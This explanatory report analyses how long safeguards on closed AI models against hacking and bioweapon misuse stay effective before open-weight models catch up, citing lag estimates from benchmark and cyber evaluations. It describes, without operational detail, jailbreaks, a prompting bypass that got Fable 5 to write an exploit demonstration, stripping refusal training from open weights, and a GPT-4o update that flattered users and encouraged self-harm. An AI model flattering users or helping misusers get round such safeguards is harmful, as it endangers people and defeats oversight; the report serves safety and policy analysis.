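# How long misuse safeguards on closed AI models last before open-weight models catch up

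## What safeguards on closed models do, and what a downloadable equivalent changes

A safeguard on an AI model is a measure that keeps the model's dangerous capabilities from people who would misuse them. Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI, which develop some of the strongest models, apply safeguards mainly to hacking and biological weapons. Most of these safeguards work because the models are closed, meaning the company runs them on computers it controls. Other developers publish models that anyone can download and run themselves, and the best of these match the strongest closed models after some months. Once that happens, someone who is refused help by a closed model may get the same help from a downloaded one.

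Closed and open-weight models differ in who holds the weights, or parameters, which are the numbers that training produces and that determine how a model responds. A closed model's weights stay on its developer's servers, and everyone else uses the model through an interface the developer controls, such as a website or an API (a channel through which other programs send requests). An open-weight model's weights are public, so anyone can download, run and modify the model. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) lists GLM-5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8, all of them Chinese, among the most capable open-weight models. Some open-weight models need specialised hardware, while others fit on a personal device.

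Many people call open-weight models "open source". *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) distinguishes the two terms because many "open" releases leave out the training data or the full code, which outsiders would need to rebuild the model. A misuser needs only the weights to run the model and change it. Licence terms are a weak obstacle. Özcan and colleagues point to allegations that Meta's open-weight models were used for Chinese military purposes that their licence forbade. Developers can also choose intermediate forms of release, such as letting only approved researchers download a model, or letting customers retrain a model that stays on the developer's servers. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) places the forms of release on a spectrum and sets the boundary of "open-weight" at the point where release becomes irreversible.

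### The layers of protection

Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, has several layers of safeguards. The innermost is refusal training, which teaches the model to decline dangerous requests. Users can sometimes get round it with unusual prompts, or "jailbreaks", so developers also put filters around the model. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), that model's filters are classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers during a conversation and block the harmful ones. Anthropic set them to block many requests that were probably harmless, so that disguised attacks would be less likely to get through. When a classifier blocks a request, the user receives a notice and a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead.

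Monitoring catches some of what the filters miss, though usually later. Anthropic keeps the data of Fable's customers for 30 days so that its staff can study jailbreaks and shut down attacks. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations, including hacking, fraud and biological misuse, that the company found and disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It covers only the operations Anthropic noticed, so readers can't use it to calculate what share of misuse the company detects. When monitoring exposes a misuser, the developer can close the account.

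Identity checks determine who can use a model and how much it will do for them. OpenAI's Daybreak programme checks the identity, trustworthiness and intended use of applicants who want to use its models for cybersecurity work, and those who pass can switch on a mode with fewer refusals. Anthropic has similarly offered one underlying model as Fable 5 for the public and as Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, for a small group of vetted defenders. Checks on ordinary customers are much less thorough. When the US government barred foreign nationals from both models on 12 June 2026, after learning of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic cut off access for everyone because it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time.

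That shutdown was an example of the last layer, withdrawing the model. The order arrived at 5:21 in the afternoon, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), and the company disabled both models the same day. It restored Fable 5 on 1 July. Developers can also reverse an update without withdrawing the model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI did this in April 2025, after outside testers found that an update to GPT-4o flattered users and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI cannot do either to downloaded copies of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people download from the hosting site Hugging Face more than three million times a month.

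Publishing a model's weights removes nearly all of these safeguards. A developer can publish a filter alongside the model, but anyone running the model can switch the filter off. Monitoring, bans and identity checks require all requests to pass through a central point, which doesn't happen when people run their own copies. A company that hosts an open-weight model can still impose these measures, but its customers can move to another host or run the model themselves.

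Refusal training stays in a model's weights after release. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, conclude that it is the only mitigation that still applies at that point, and that a small number of harmful training examples can undo it. An attacker can get those examples from the model itself with the right prompts. The conclusion is more credible because Z.ai, which develops the GLM models, co-wrote the framework. Thinking Machines, another open-weight developer, takes the same view of its own releases in *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, which rejects refusals as a durable safeguard for any model whose weights are public. Developers can also keep dangerous material out of the training data, which UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, rates among the most important measures for open-weight models. Separate experiments have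 tested how well such built-in protections resist further training.

### What open weights are good for

The benefits of open-weight models also come from the loss of central control. Tse and colleagues group them into outside scrutiny, research, wider adoption and a broader spread of power. Hospitals or ministries can run a model on their own premises without sending sensitive records to a foreign company. Speakers of languages that large developers neglect can adapt a model to their needs, and security teams can run one on their own systems without depending on a handful of suppliers.

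Open weights also help safety research, some of which requires access to a model's internals that an API does not give. Casper and colleagues credit the release of DeepSeek's R1 model with enabling independent safety research on a system near the frontier (the highest capability of any model at the time). Thinking Machines adds that researchers learned how shallow refusal training is only because they could study open weights. The economic gains are harder to estimate. Özcan and colleagues found few studies of open-weight models and argue by analogy from open-source software, for which one econometric study projects a long-run contribution of about 2.2% to national GDP.

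### Why a substitute weakens a refusal

The case for doubting that safeguards on closed models can last runs in four steps:

1. A closed model becomes the first to have some dangerous capability, and its safeguards keep most misusers away from it.
2. Some months later a developer publishes an open-weight model that performs the same task about as well.
3. A misuser strips the refusals out of the downloaded model, or takes a copy from which somebody else has stripped them.
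4. From then on, a refusal by the closed model stops only people who will not or cannot use the other one.

The argument applies to a level of capability but is easily misapplied to a whole model. Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, four days after Anthropic had switched off Fable 5. Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, objected that near-frontier hacking ability was spreading to everyone just as regulation cut off access to the frontier itself, even for defenders. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested GLM-5.2 and found that its safeguards allowed help with developing exploits (code that takes advantage of a software flaw). It rated the model's cyber ability level with that of Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model from February. If that rating is right, Saxe was right about tasks that Opus 4.6 could do, since attackers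 now had a substitute for it. For tasks that only Fable 5 or Mythos 5 could do, the safeguards on those models still mattered as much as before.

The bypass behind the June order is a smaller example. Amazon researchers had prompted Fable 5 into identifying several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, writing code that showed how to exploit one. Anthropic then found that every weaker model it tested could produce the same demonstration, including Kimi K2.7, from a series whose K2 and K3 models are open-weight. Anthropic nonetheless trained a new classifier, which blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless programming requests. The company had an obvious interest in showing that weaker models could do the same thing. If its tests are right, though, the classifier gets in the way of some honest programmers while hindering attackers very little, since they could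 use a weaker model instead.

At least for a while, many people will be unable to run the largest open-weight models, which need expensive hardware and skilled operators. Tse and colleagues therefore expect the added risk at the frontier to come mainly from well-resourced misusers. They distinguish four tiers: ordinary users with off-the-shelf tools, skilled developers who can retrain a model on a single machine, professional teams, and actors with the resources of an AI developer. However, a professional team can strip the safeguards once and post the result for ordinary users to download. Saxe expects criminals to go further and sell access to hosted copies, much as they already sell malware and stolen passwords, so buyers would not need their own hardware to run the model.

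### Five dates

People who say open-weight models are "six months behind" often don't specify which two events are six months apart. Five dates matter, three of them on the closed side.

A developer first has the capability internally, on a date it may never publish. It may then give a limited group access before releasing the model to the public. The gap between limited and public access, once easy to ignore, is now substantial. Anthropic at first limited Mythos-class capability to a handful of organisations because it thought no existing safeguards were sufficient, and Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that the public version followed less than three months later. OpenAI also gave a small set of approved customers access to GPT-5.6 first, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026).

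The fourth date is the publication of matching weights. Here too, the announcement of a model can come well before its weights are published. Z.ai gave only selected security partners access to GLM-5.3 when it announced the model in August 2026, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). It published the weights later. The last date is when a given misuser can use the weights, which varies by misuser. For someone with only a home computer, it may depend on smaller models catching up. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a collection of studies by a research institute that tracks AI progress, includes a 2025 estimate that models small enough for consumer graphics cards match frontier performance within a year.

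A hypothetical example shows how much the measured gap depends on the choice of dates. Suppose a closed developer has a model in January that can carry out one kind of attack. It gives selected security teams access in March and releases the model to the public, with filters, in June. Another developer publishes the weights of an equally capable model in October. A well-equipped attacker uses them at once, but a small criminal group has to wait until the following January, when somebody offers a copy without safeguards as a cheap service.

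| Counting from | To matching weights (October) | To use by the small group (next January) |
|---|---|---|
| Internal capability (January) | 9 months | 12 months |
| Limited access (March) | 7 months | 10 months |
| Public release (June) | 4 months | 7 months |

The same events give a delay of anywhere from four months to a year, depending on what is measured. The security teams had seven months to find and fix flaws before anyone could download a model with the same capability. The filters on the public model delayed the well-equipped attacker by four months and the small group by seven.

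Caution can also distort the figure. If the closed developer delays its public release from June to August and nothing else changes, the interval from public release to matching open weights falls from four months to two. Open-weight models then appear to be catching up faster, although no misuser has gained access any sooner. Similarly, a study that dates the open-weight model from a monitored trial in August, two months before its weights come out, will understate how long the capability stayed under someone's control.

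### Lag and safeguard lifetime

The lag is the time from the first closed model at a given level of capability to the first open-weight model at that level. Researchers can estimate it from test scores and release dates, and Epoch AI lists recent estimates of four months for general capability and six to seven months for hacking. Safeguard lifetime is how long safeguards on closed models are the main barrier between misusers and a capability. Test scores can't measure it, because it depends on what misusers try and whether they succeed. The lag serves as an estimate of safeguard lifetime, but it can be too long or too short.

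The lifetime is shorter than the lag if misusers get past the safeguards before any open-weight model catches up. Anthropic thinks perfect resistance to jailbreaks is probably impossible at present for any developer, and expects that someone will eventually find a universal jailbreak, which unlocks a wide range of dangerous behaviour. A narrow jailbreak does less damage, and the developer can often fix it within weeks. Theft of the weights would be worse, because the thief could run the model without any of the developer's filters and the developer could not take it back. Misusers could also switch to a rival's closed model with similar ability and weaker safeguards, which the lag leaves out because it covers only open-weight models.

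Other factors make safeguards last longer than the lag between closed and open-weight models. Misusers may stay with the closed model out of habit or convenience, and there is still little evidence on how many switch after a refusal. Some lack the hardware or skill to run an open-weight model. An open-weight model may also match a closed one on a test but fail at the long, messy task that a real attack requires.

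The lag therefore most closely matches the delay for people who can run and retrain a large model but cannot break the filters on a closed one. Teams skilled at jailbreaking may not need to wait for the open-weight model, while amateurs may still be unable to run or retrain it long after its release.

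## How the lag in general capability is measured

Researchers measure the lag by finding the first closed model that scored at least as high as a given open-weight model on the same test, then counting the time between the two releases. For example, GLM-5.2 scored 152.0 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a scale of general ability, in Epoch AI's September 2026 data. The first closed model to reach that level was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 153.1 and came out on 18 November 2025. Z.ai published GLM-5.2's weights 210 days later, on 16 June 2026, a lag of about seven months.

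The measured lag depends heavily on which scale the researcher uses and what counts as a match. Some open-weight models are two months behind on one reasonable scale and more than eight months behind on another.

### Putting many tests on one scale

Any single test can distinguish between models only for a short time, because weak models all score near zero and strong ones all score near 100%. Comparing a model from 2023 with one from 2026 therefore requires linking several tests.

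The ECI does this with a method that Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, describe. Each model gets one number for its capability. Each test, or benchmark, gets a number for its difficulty and another, its slope, for how quickly scores rise as models improve. The expected score then follows an S-shaped curve:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

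On a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.2, a model with a capability of 150 should score 50%, one at 160 should score 88%, and one at 170 should score 98%. Going from 170 to 180 adds less than two percentage points, so at that level the benchmark's scores no longer distinguish between models.

Two models that took different tests can still be compared if other models' scores link those tests. If one model took only an easy maths test and another only a hard programming test, the scores of a third model that took both show how much harder the second test is. Ho and colleagues estimated the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together for about 200 models and 40 benchmarks, by finding the values that best reproduce the known scores. They liken the result to the Elo ratings of chess players.

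The ECI's scale is arbitrary, with Epoch AI setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch rates a model only if it has results on at least four benchmarks. Since every new result enters the same calculation, old scores can change. GPT-5.5 Pro scored about 159 in May 2026 and about 162 in September. A model with a low overall ECI can also still be very good in one field, which may be the only field a misuser cares about.

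### The estimates from 2024 to 2026

Epoch AI's first widely reported estimate of the lag, in November 2024, was about one year. Time magazine illustrated it with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which took about 16 months to match the original GPT-4.

In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models lagged closed models by 3.5 months on average, though the 90% confidence interval was wide, running from 1.1 months to 5.3. It plotted the best closed and open-weight scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) over time, then measured the time between the two lines at each score where it could. The difference in score on a given date averaged 7 points.

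Much of the drop from a year to three months comes from the change of method rather than from open models catching up. The October average goes back to January 2023, so it includes the period when the lag was supposedly a year. Estimates for Llama 3.1 405B show how much methods can disagree. It was 16 months behind when counted from GPT-4. In December 2026, Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* put it 71 days behind, counting from the release of GPT-4o. Epoch AI's October analysis rated it level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best closed model at the time, which would mean no lag. Closed models had improved little between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which came out 14 months later and scored only 2.6 points higher on the ECI. When progress is that slow, a small disagreement about one score can change the estimated lag by a year.

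In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated an average lag of four months, or 8 ECI points. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. To test significance, it resampled the benchmark scores many times and refitted the index each time. An open-weight model counted as level if it scored higher than the closed model in at least 5% of these trials. This rule is generous to open-weight models, and the average lag rises to six months if their central estimate has to be higher than the closed model's.

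Raschka's figures are the most recent, and use the Progress Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends* describes the index as an estimate of general capability from item response theory, a family of statistical methods that also includes the ECI. The Chinese developer Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 337, on 4 November 2026. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level on 1 September, so the lag was 64 days.

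By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days, because nobody had released a better open-weight model in the intervening 29 days. It increases by one day every day until a better open-weight model comes out, and then it drops. Averaging the lag over calendar days, as Epoch AI did in May, therefore gives a higher figure than measuring it on release days. If each new model arrived 64 days behind and remained the best open-weight model for 60 days, the lag would rise from 64 to 124 days and average 94.

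Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, was much further behind. It scored 323, which Claude Fable 5 had reached 175 days before Ergo's weights came out on 1 December. This lag matters a good deal for competition between American and Chinese developers but less for misuse, because anyone who could download Ergo could already download Kimi, which scored higher.

### Converting points into months

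Dividing the gap in points by the number of points the frontier gains each year gives the lag in years. The May estimate equates 8 points with four months, which implies that the frontier gains 24 points a year. However, Epoch AI's September data show a gain of about 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate an 8-point gap is a lag of almost seven months.

Much of the mismatch comes from counting statistical ties as matches, which shortens the measured lag in time but not in points. The stricter estimate of six months implies 16 points a year, close to the trend. The remaining difference is unsurprising because the frontier advances in jumps, so a five-month window can be unrepresentative.

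The speed of improvement has also changed. Models that don't reason at length before answering improved by only 6 points a year, and at that rate an 8-point gap would take 16 months to close. When frontier models improve faster, the lag in months can therefore shrink even if open-weight models remain just as many points behind.

The lag can also be short even when the difference in ability is large. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) found that GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, the same as GPT-5.4, a closed model from 3.4 months earlier. Claude Fable 5 had already scored 60.

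### Whether open-weight models are catching up

The trend is harder to establish than the current lag. In June 2026, *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, 2026) drew a straight line through the shrinking lag on the same Intelligence Index, and the line reached zero on that date. The prediction was a joke, but it made a serious point. When Dborin repeated the exercise on 18 separate benchmarks, the average lag was nearly flat at just under five months. The lag in coding had shrunk from 15 months to a month or two, but on most other tests it had grown slightly. On 3 December, Raschka measured a lag of 93 days.

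In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) think the catch-up time roughly halves with each era of AI development. They compare models only on tests from the models' own era. An open-weight model took 8.5 months to match o1-preview, the first reasoning model, and another took 4.8 months to pass Claude Opus 4.5, which they treat as the start of the era of agents (models that carry out long tasks with tools). But three eras are very few data points, and the result depends on which closed model is chosen as the starting point. Open-weight models needed six months to pass GPT-5.2, which scored higher than Opus 4.5 on the same tests.

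The choice of scale can reverse the trend. The table compares the lags that yaroslavvb and Raschka calculated on Artificial Analysis' scales with lags from Epoch AI's September 2026 scores. The Epoch lags are counted from the first closed model with an equal or higher ECI.

| Open-weight model | Weights published | Lag on Artificial Analysis' scales | Lag on the ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | December 2024 | 9.8 months | 3.5 months |
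| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 4.3 months | 1.1 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | 2.2 months | 8.5 months |
| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | 3.4 months | 6.9 months |

Across these four models, the lag shrinks on one company's scales and grows on the other's. Random error explains some of this, but probably not all. Even the top of the 90% confidence interval for DeepSeek V4 Pro's ECI puts it five months behind closed models, more than twice the 2.2-month lag in the other column. Dborin's results suggest that the mix of tasks is a likelier cause, because open-weight models appear to catch up faster on an index with a lot of coding in it. This evidence isn't enough to say with confidence whether the general lag is shrinking or growing.

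### Public tests flatter open-weight models

Developers can tune a model to a public benchmark because anyone can read its questions. They may train on the questions by accident, or build practice tasks that closely resemble them. Private benchmarks, whose questions stay hidden, are harder to prepare for.

The lag can be measured as the time between a closed model first reaching a given score on a benchmark and an open-weight model reaching the same score. Across about 110 such intervals on 17 benchmarks, the lag in 2026 was 8 to 10 months on the eight private benchmarks and 4 to 6 months on the nine public ones. On both sets, the lag was shortest around the release of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and has grown since.

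The private figure may be somewhat too high. To keep their questions secret, testers often run Chinese open-weight models through outside hosting companies, and a badly configured host can lower a model's score. Some "private" questions have also been exposed, but only to closed-model developers. OpenAI has had access to part of FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, and closed models have received questions from the ARC-AGI reasoning tests through their APIs. Both problems make open-weight models look further behind than they are. Testers also tend to run more closed models than open ones, which gives closed models more chances of a lucky early score.

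Other evidence is consistent with the private tests. Epoch AI warns that the ECI may understate the gap because open-weight developers seem to tune their models more to public benchmarks. On its own test of reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture, open-weight models trailed by about seven months. Cloutier and colleagues scored Kimi K3 above Claude Fable 5 on their chosen benchmarks but preferred Fable for their daily work.

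Real misuse is more like a task that developers have not trained their models for than like a public benchmark. Four months is therefore probably the low end of the range for general capability, and about six to ten months is more plausible for unfamiliar tasks. The lags in particular dangerous skills must be measured separately.

### Capabilities missing from the average

All these estimates measure the lag from a closed model's release, so they leave out the time its developer had it internally, as well as models that are never released. Cloutier and colleagues report that GPT-4 finished training 218 days before its release. They estimate a gap of about 114 days for the model behind Claude Fable 5, assuming that training ended in mid-February 2026.

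Averaging only completed lags can also understate the typical lag, because it leaves out capabilities that open-weight models have not matched yet. Suppose open-weight models have matched three capabilities after 3, 4 and 5 months, but have not matched two others that closed models reached 8 and 10 months ago. The three completed lags average four months, but the average for all five would be six months even if open-weight models matched the other two today.

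On a single scale this bias is modest, because the unmatched levels are also the newest. On 3 December, every level above Kimi K3.1 Pro's score of 337 was at most 93 days old. The bias can be much worse across separate abilities. Open-weight models might match closed ones at mathematics within months but take years to match them at another task, and the average would exclude that task until they did.

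One remedy is to measure only how long ago closed models first reached the level of today's best open-weight model, as Raschka and Epoch AI's May study do. This lag has a definite value, and researchers can compare it fairly from one year to the next. But it does not forecast future progress. Claude Fable 5.2 led Raschka's ranking with 368 points, 31 more than Kimi, and nobody yet knows how long an open-weight model will take to reach that score.

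### The further wait for consumer hardware

Most of these models are too large for a home computer. In August 2025 Epoch AI estimated the lag for models that fit on one top-end gaming graphics card, such as Nvidia's RTX 5090, which then cost under $2,500. The best of them matched the best closed models from 6 to 12 months earlier. Epoch AI cautioned that the lag in real use might be longer, because developers of small models are more likely to tune them to particular benchmarks.

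A newer comparison gives a lag at the top of that range. Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B, released in April 2026, has 35 billion parameters and fits on such a card when compressed. Epoch AI gave it an ECI of 145.0. The first closed model to score above that was OpenAI's o3, released 12 months earlier. Given the confidence interval for Qwen's score, the lag could be anywhere from 8 to 16 months. In the same month, Kimi K2.6, which is far too large for a gaming card, was five months behind on the same scale, so a user limited to a single card was about seven months further behind.

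Matching the strongest open-weight models on a gaming computer may take longer than the delays measured so far. In *The Desktop Frontier*, a talk to software engineers, Osman (2026) predicted that one RTX 5090 would be able to run a model as capable as GLM-5.2 in roughly 18 months. Closed models had reached GLM-5.2's ECI in November 2025, so the total lag from closed model to gaming computer would be about two years, though this estimate rests on one practitioner's forecast.

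## The lag in hacking capability

In tests of hacking ability, the best open-weight models of 2026 were about four to seven months behind the best closed ones. The lag is usually shorter on self-contained tasks, such as exploiting one known flaw, than on long attacks across a network. GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August 2026, is the clearest example of an open-weight model catching up. It wrote browser exploits nearly as well as Claude Mythos Preview, a closed model that Anthropic had announced less than five months earlier and kept from the public.

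Hacking is easier to test than most dangerous abilities because a computer can check whether an attack worked. Testers give the model a program or simulated network with known flaws and see whether it reaches its target. CAISI and UK AISI, the American and British government AI institutes, tested closed American models with the filters turned off. The resulting lags are therefore based on what the models can do, which may be much more than the public versions will do.

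### The British tests

The most detailed estimate comes from UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026. It compares two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, with earlier closed models on short tasks and on simulated networks.

Each of the 70 short tasks tested a particular skill, such as finding software flaws, breaking cryptography or working out what a program does without its source code. Eighteen suited people with a technical background but little knowledge of security. Another 25 called for one to three years of experience, 19 for three to ten years, and eight for more than a decade. Each model had five attempts at every task and could use up to 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per attempt.

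GLM-5.2 succeeded about as often as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, the strongest closed models from four months earlier. This was true at all four difficulty levels, although the expert level had only eight tasks, too few for a precise comparison. DeepSeek V4 Pro did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. When UK AISI raised the token limit to 50 million and used its full set of 96 tasks, each open-weight model still matched the same closed models.

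The main network test, "The Last Ones", simulates a company with about 20 machines. A model starts with access to one part of the network and must complete 32 steps in order. UK AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Each model made ten runs of up to 100 million tokens.

On this test GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. It matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best closed models at hacking. DeepSeek's lag on the network was therefore more than seven months, compared with five on the short tasks. Results on the institute's other simulated networks were broadly similar.

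The open-weight models were also cheaper. At advertised prices, a full run on the network cost roughly $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. An attacker could run DeepSeek's model about 70 times for the price of one Opus run, though the extra runs would not help if the model got stuck in the same place every time. On short tasks that both models in each pair always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task compared with $6.12 for GLM-5.2, and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 compared with $0.28 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. UK AISI ran the open-weight models through other hosts, so its actual costs may have differed.

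UK AISI concluded that the lag had narrowed to between four and seven months, from six to ten months in its unpublished tests of open-weight models released from January to September 2025. The lag has plausibly narrowed, but the new range is based on two models and overlaps with the old one. GLM-5.2 had also caught up only with the frontier of February 2026. In April, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 showed some of the biggest jumps in hacking ability that the institute had seen since it began testing in 2023. It warned that its results could not be used to predict whether open-weight models would repeat those jumps.

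The simulated networks are easier targets than well-defended real ones because no staff or software respond to attacks, and a model is not penalised for setting off alarms. This makes both closed and open-weight models look more dangerous than they would be against a careful company. UK AISI probably underestimated the open-weight models slightly, though not the closed ones, because it did not tune its set-up to get the best out of open-weight models.

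### Why long attacks give a longer lag

A small difference in reliability matters much more in a long attack than in a short one. Suppose one model completes each step 97% of the time and another 90%. On single-step tasks, they score seven points apart. If they must complete 32 steps in a row and any failure ends the run, the better model finishes 38% of its runs and the weaker one 3%. The better model completes 20 steps on average, and the weaker one about nine. An open-weight model can therefore come close to a closed model on short tasks and still need several more months of progress to match it on a long attack.

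Real models can retry a failed step, so they do better than this calculation suggests. But a missing skill holds a model back more in a long attack than in a set of 70 separate tasks, because failing one step stops it from reaching the later ones. UK AISI could not tell whether models stalled because they lacked a particular hacking skill or because they could not keep a long plan going. The difference matters for misuse because a human hacker could take over for one difficult step and then hand the work back to the model, but would save much less labour if the model needed supervision throughout.

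The longer lag on networks is weaker evidence than the lag on short tasks, because UK AISI has far fewer networks than tasks. However, the security company Irregular found a similar pattern. In its *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, the model did better on limited technical problems than on attacks with several stages or open-ended research on real software.

Results also depend on the harness, the software around a model that gives it tools, divides up the work and checks its answers. Iozzo found in *How harnesses and post-training close the open-weight bug-finding gap* that open-weight models trailed Anthropic's Opus at finding flaws in harder programs, but that a good harness closed most of the gap. The effect was even larger in an experiment in *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026), where the system found all nine target flaws with the help of a purpose-built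 harness and none without it.

That harness took months of work and considerable expertise, so restrictions on the best models may still hold back a typical attacker. However, the paper argues that states and organised criminals have the expertise, and that anyone can use a harness once it is published. For such groups, the real lag is probably shorter than a test with a standard harness suggests. How much shorter depends on whether the same harness would improve closed models equally.

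### American and independent estimates

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) agrees with the British result for short tasks. CAISI combined several hacking benchmarks into one scale, using a simplified version of the ECI formula that gives every task the same slope. A model 400 points above another has ten times the odds of solving a given task, so if the weaker model solves a task half the time, the stronger one solves it 91% of the time. On this scale, GLM-5.2 was level with Opus 4.6, which was released four months before it. In general ability, CAISI found it level with GPT-5.2, which was released six months before it.

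CAISI's individual scores show how far the best models had advanced in the meantime. GLM-5.2 scored 21% on ExploitBench, where models write exploits for 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. Mythos Preview, announced only ten weeks before GLM-5.2 came out, scored 57%. On a set of difficult security puzzles, GLM-5.2 scored 39% and Mythos Preview scored 66%.

Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm, measured the lag using time horizons, a method from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. A model's time horizon is how long a human expert would need, in hours, for tasks that the model completes half the time. Lyptus worked with ten security professionals, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. They helped estimate how long people would need for a new set of 291 tasks, 4o4-ai reports, and the study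 also drew on seven existing benchmarks.

The best closed models in that study, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, had time horizons of just over three hours. agentlab-fun's *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* gives a lag of 5.7 months for GLM-5, a predecessor of GLM-5.2. By coincidence, the frontier's time horizon had also doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, so a model that far behind the trend would have a time horizon about half as long.

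The time horizon depends heavily on how much computing the tester allows. Lyptus normally allowed two million tokens per task. When it gave GPT-5.3-Codex ten million tokens for the tasks the model had failed, the model's horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours. At the usual rate of progress, that increase would have taken about ten months. A second try at failed tasks can only raise a score, so this somewhat overstates the effect of the extra tokens. Even so, an attacker who gives an open-weight model five times as many tokens might make up the whole lag, provided the model benefits from them as much as GPT-5.3-Codex did.

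Time horizons from different studies are not comparable. Peters (2025), in *extending cyber task horizons*, found a horizon of only six minutes for the best models of June 2025, though with a similar doubling time of about five months. At that rate, the horizon would have reached only about 20 minutes by early 2026, so much of the rise to three hours must come from differences between the studies, such as Peters giving the models a single attempt at each task.

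The most recent estimate comes from Epoch AI, which keeps a version of the ECI for hacking. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, reports that GLM-5.3 scored highest among open-weight models on this index, level with the closed frontier of six to seven months earlier. Counting back from GLM-5.3's release in August gives the closed models of January and February, but Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, count back from their newsletter of 23 October, which gives late March or April, around the time of Mythos Preview.

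| Open-weight model | Tester and test | Level with | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | Lyptus, time horizon | Trend of closed models | 5.7 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | UK AISI, short tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | UK AISI, simulated network | Below Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |
| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI, short tasks | Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI, simulated network | Opus 4.5 | Almost 7 months |
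| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, combined scale | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.3 | Epoch AI, hacking version of the ECI | Closed frontier | 6 to 7 months |

The estimates agree fairly well, considering how different the tests are. They don't establish a trend, because the testers used different methods for successive models. For example, the table shows a longer lag for GLM-5.3 than for GLM-5.2, but Epoch AI's scale might have given GLM-5.2 a longer lag than CAISI's did.

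### Kimi K3

The two government institutes jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July 2026, shortly before its weights came out. Their preliminary assessment (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026) placed it above GLM-5.2 but well below the best closed models. It scored 32% on ExploitBench, against 24% for GLM-5.2. On the simulated network it reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models.

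ExploitBench gives partial credit for early stages of an attack, such as making the program crash, which can make a model look more dangerous than it is. Kimi K3 scored 32% without taking full control of the program in any of the 41 tasks. The strongest closed models took full control in 20 tasks on average.

On the simulated network, Kimi K3 completed all 32 steps in one of its ten runs. The institutes concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once given initial access. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the network and that a second closed model did so in two of ten attempts. Moonshot planned to publish Kimi K3's weights by 27 July, 111 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

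By this measure the lag was less than four months, but one success in ten is a low standard for having caught up. By then, the best closed models completed the network in six or seven of ten attempts. An attacker who can make many attempts may need only one success, at least on a network where failed attempts raise no alarm. Reliability matters more against a target that detects intruders, and in reliability Kimi K3 was further behind than 111 days suggests. None of these tests covers Kimi K3.1 Pro, its more capable successor.

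### From Mythos Preview to GLM-5.3

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* (Chmura, 2026) describes how the company withheld the model from commercial release and offered it for defensive work through a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic considered Mythos Preview the first model that could build sophisticated exploits from start to finish without human help.

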